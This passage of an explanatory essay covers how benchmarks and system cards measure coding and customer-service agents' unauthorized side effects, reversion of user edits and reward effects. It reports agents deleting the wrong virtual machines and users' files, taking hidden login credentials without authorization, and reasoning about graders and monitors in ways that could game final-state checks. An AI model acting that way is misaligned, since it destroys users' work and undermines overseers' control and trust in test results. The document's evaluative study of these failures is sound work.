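Reads are harder to check because they change nothing, and SABench ignores them. A tester could log them and compare them with a list of permitted reads, but an agent often has to look through several records to find the right one, so the list would have to be broad. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the last row, where the shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation but an agent can reach the correct database state without it.

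Some harm lies outside the recorded state. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong company, deleting the message from the sender's account does not remove it from the recipient's. SABench marks each change that reaches somebody outside the workspace. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes included at least one such change, and these runs made up 7.6 per cent of all runs. The benchmark does not measure how serious the consequences would be.

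Coding agents can do damage in more places than customer-service agents because they often have direct access to a computer's command line. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes harm, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It warns that apparent success may reassure users and keep them from noticing the harm. To detect weakened access controls, a tester has to record permissions and system settings as well as file contents.

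Outside a simulation, the database also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as new orders that a real shop receives while the agent is working. A tester who compared the final database with the one from before the agent started would attribute those orders to the agent. The tester would need an initial inaction baseline, meaning the state the database would have reached if the agent had done nothing, which is hard to compute. SABench's rule avoids this problem because it counts only changes that the agent made.

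### Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes training a model not to revert a user's edits. The models behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user therefore made conflicting edits to the files, and the model received a reward if it did not revert them at any point in the run.

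OpenAI added this prohibition to the reward after seeing the mistake. Like the penalties that designers add for each observed accident, it doesn't cover anything else a coding agent might damage. It also applies throughout the run, so a model that reverted an edit and then restored it would presumably lose the reward, although it could pass a final-state check.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76. OpenAI trained the last two with the simulated user, but scores had already risen by 0.04 between the first two, and each new model differed from its predecessor in many other ways. Nobody can tell how much the reward contributed without comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with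 the reward and one without it.

The next rise was larger, to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has two possible causes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes both the same reward and new instructions in the Codex software for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that earlier evaluations had relied on extra prompting. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without this prompting, and the largest, Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table.

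A model that did nothing would avoid overwriting the user's work, so a score for avoidance alone can reward inactivity. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a score for completing a difficult task without overwriting anything. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on it. If Sol's scores on the two measures come from the same runs, Sol left the user's work alone but failed the task in about 39 per cent of them.

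### Undoing one's own work and nobody else's

A harder test is whether the agent can undo its changes when the user asks. Suppose an agent has edited ten files and the user has meanwhile edited two others. If the user then says the agent's approach was a mistake, the agent should restore the ten files it edited and leave the user's two unchanged.

One quick way to undo an agent's work is to run a command that returns the whole project to its last saved version. This restores the starting state, but it also destroys any of the user's edits that have not been saved to the project's history. The correct result is the initial inaction baseline, the state the project would be in if the agent had never acted, which includes the user's edits. If those edits built on the agent's work, the correct result is unclear.

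OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for this kind of clean-up after long runs, alongside the ordinary test of avoidance.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions in the ordinary test, but worse on both clean-up measures. Although it had received a reward for leaving the user's edits in place, it preserved the user's work in few of the clean-up tests. OpenAI then trained models to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on both measures.

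A low score on the clean-up tests shows that good behaviour in one setting did not reliably carry over to another where the same edits needed protection. It does not mean that the earlier training had no effect, because the tests were deliberately difficult.

### From the reward to the trained model

The vase calculation describes an agent that finds the best-scoring policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that a trained model need not be such an agent, or even have reward as a goal. Reward in training strengthens whatever tendencies produced the rewarded behaviour, and those depend on what the model happened to do and why. The resulting model may therefore have a goal other than reward, or follow habits that once led to it.

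An incentive can affect a learner only if the learner tries the relevant behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues' agents began by acting at random on a small board, so they soon tried putting the vase back on the belt. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, and it may almost never try to undo a finished task. If it does so by chance once in 100,000 runs, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that it will do so at all in 10,000 training runs, and the incentive will probably never have any effect.

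This weakens the case for the state-based remedy in such models, because a bad incentive may do no harm. It also weakens any guarantee the remedy would provide. A model trained with a reward for every step in which a vase is whole might learn to protect vases, to hold still after picking something up or to keep things off conveyor belts. All three habits could earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour in another room. The Codex results are consistent with this, because a habit of working around a user's edits can earn the reward without helping the model tell which edits are the user's when it has to delete some.

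Turner's argument is compatible with trained models paying attention to how testers score them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used another model to search the written reasoning for passages about grading, reward or monitoring. Sol produced more of these than GPT-5.5 on a set of evaluations. The passages were especially common when the coding task was impossible and very rare in simulations of ordinary use. A model that works out which part of the state a tester will inspect could leave that part in order and neglect the rest, so a good result on a final-state check is weaker evidence when the model's reasoning mentions the check. The passages alone don't show that this reasoning changed what the model did.

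### Agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI simulated how Sol would continue real internal coding sessions. It counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took these actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI described the rate as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as 0.00251, or about one in 400, based on a reading of OpenAI's chart. The rate is a share of simulated continuations, each judged on its last turn, rather than of completed jobs.

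Two of OpenAI's examples correspond to gaps in final-state checks. In one, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. Comparing saved files would not reveal all of that loss, because some of the work may never have been saved.

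In the other example, a job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorized this. A tester who looked only at the job would find it running, as requested.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to a habit of treating actions as allowed unless they are clearly prohibited, which is the opposite of the default in SABench. OpenAI also suspects that Sol's greater persistence contributed, and it observed stronger effects when the instructions emphasized persistence.

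Users reported similar damage after the release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a screenshot showed a message from the agent acknowledging that it had cleared database tables by mistakenly running destructive tests. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said that the agent had removed almost all the files on his Mac after he gave it full access to the computer. These individual reports cannot establish how often such accidents happen.

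OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long runs. The company also says that measuring and reducing actions that go beyond the user's intent is a major focus of its research for future models.

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so none of these cases shows which reward, if any, caused the behaviour, or whether the model learned from rewards for finished states, single events or something else.
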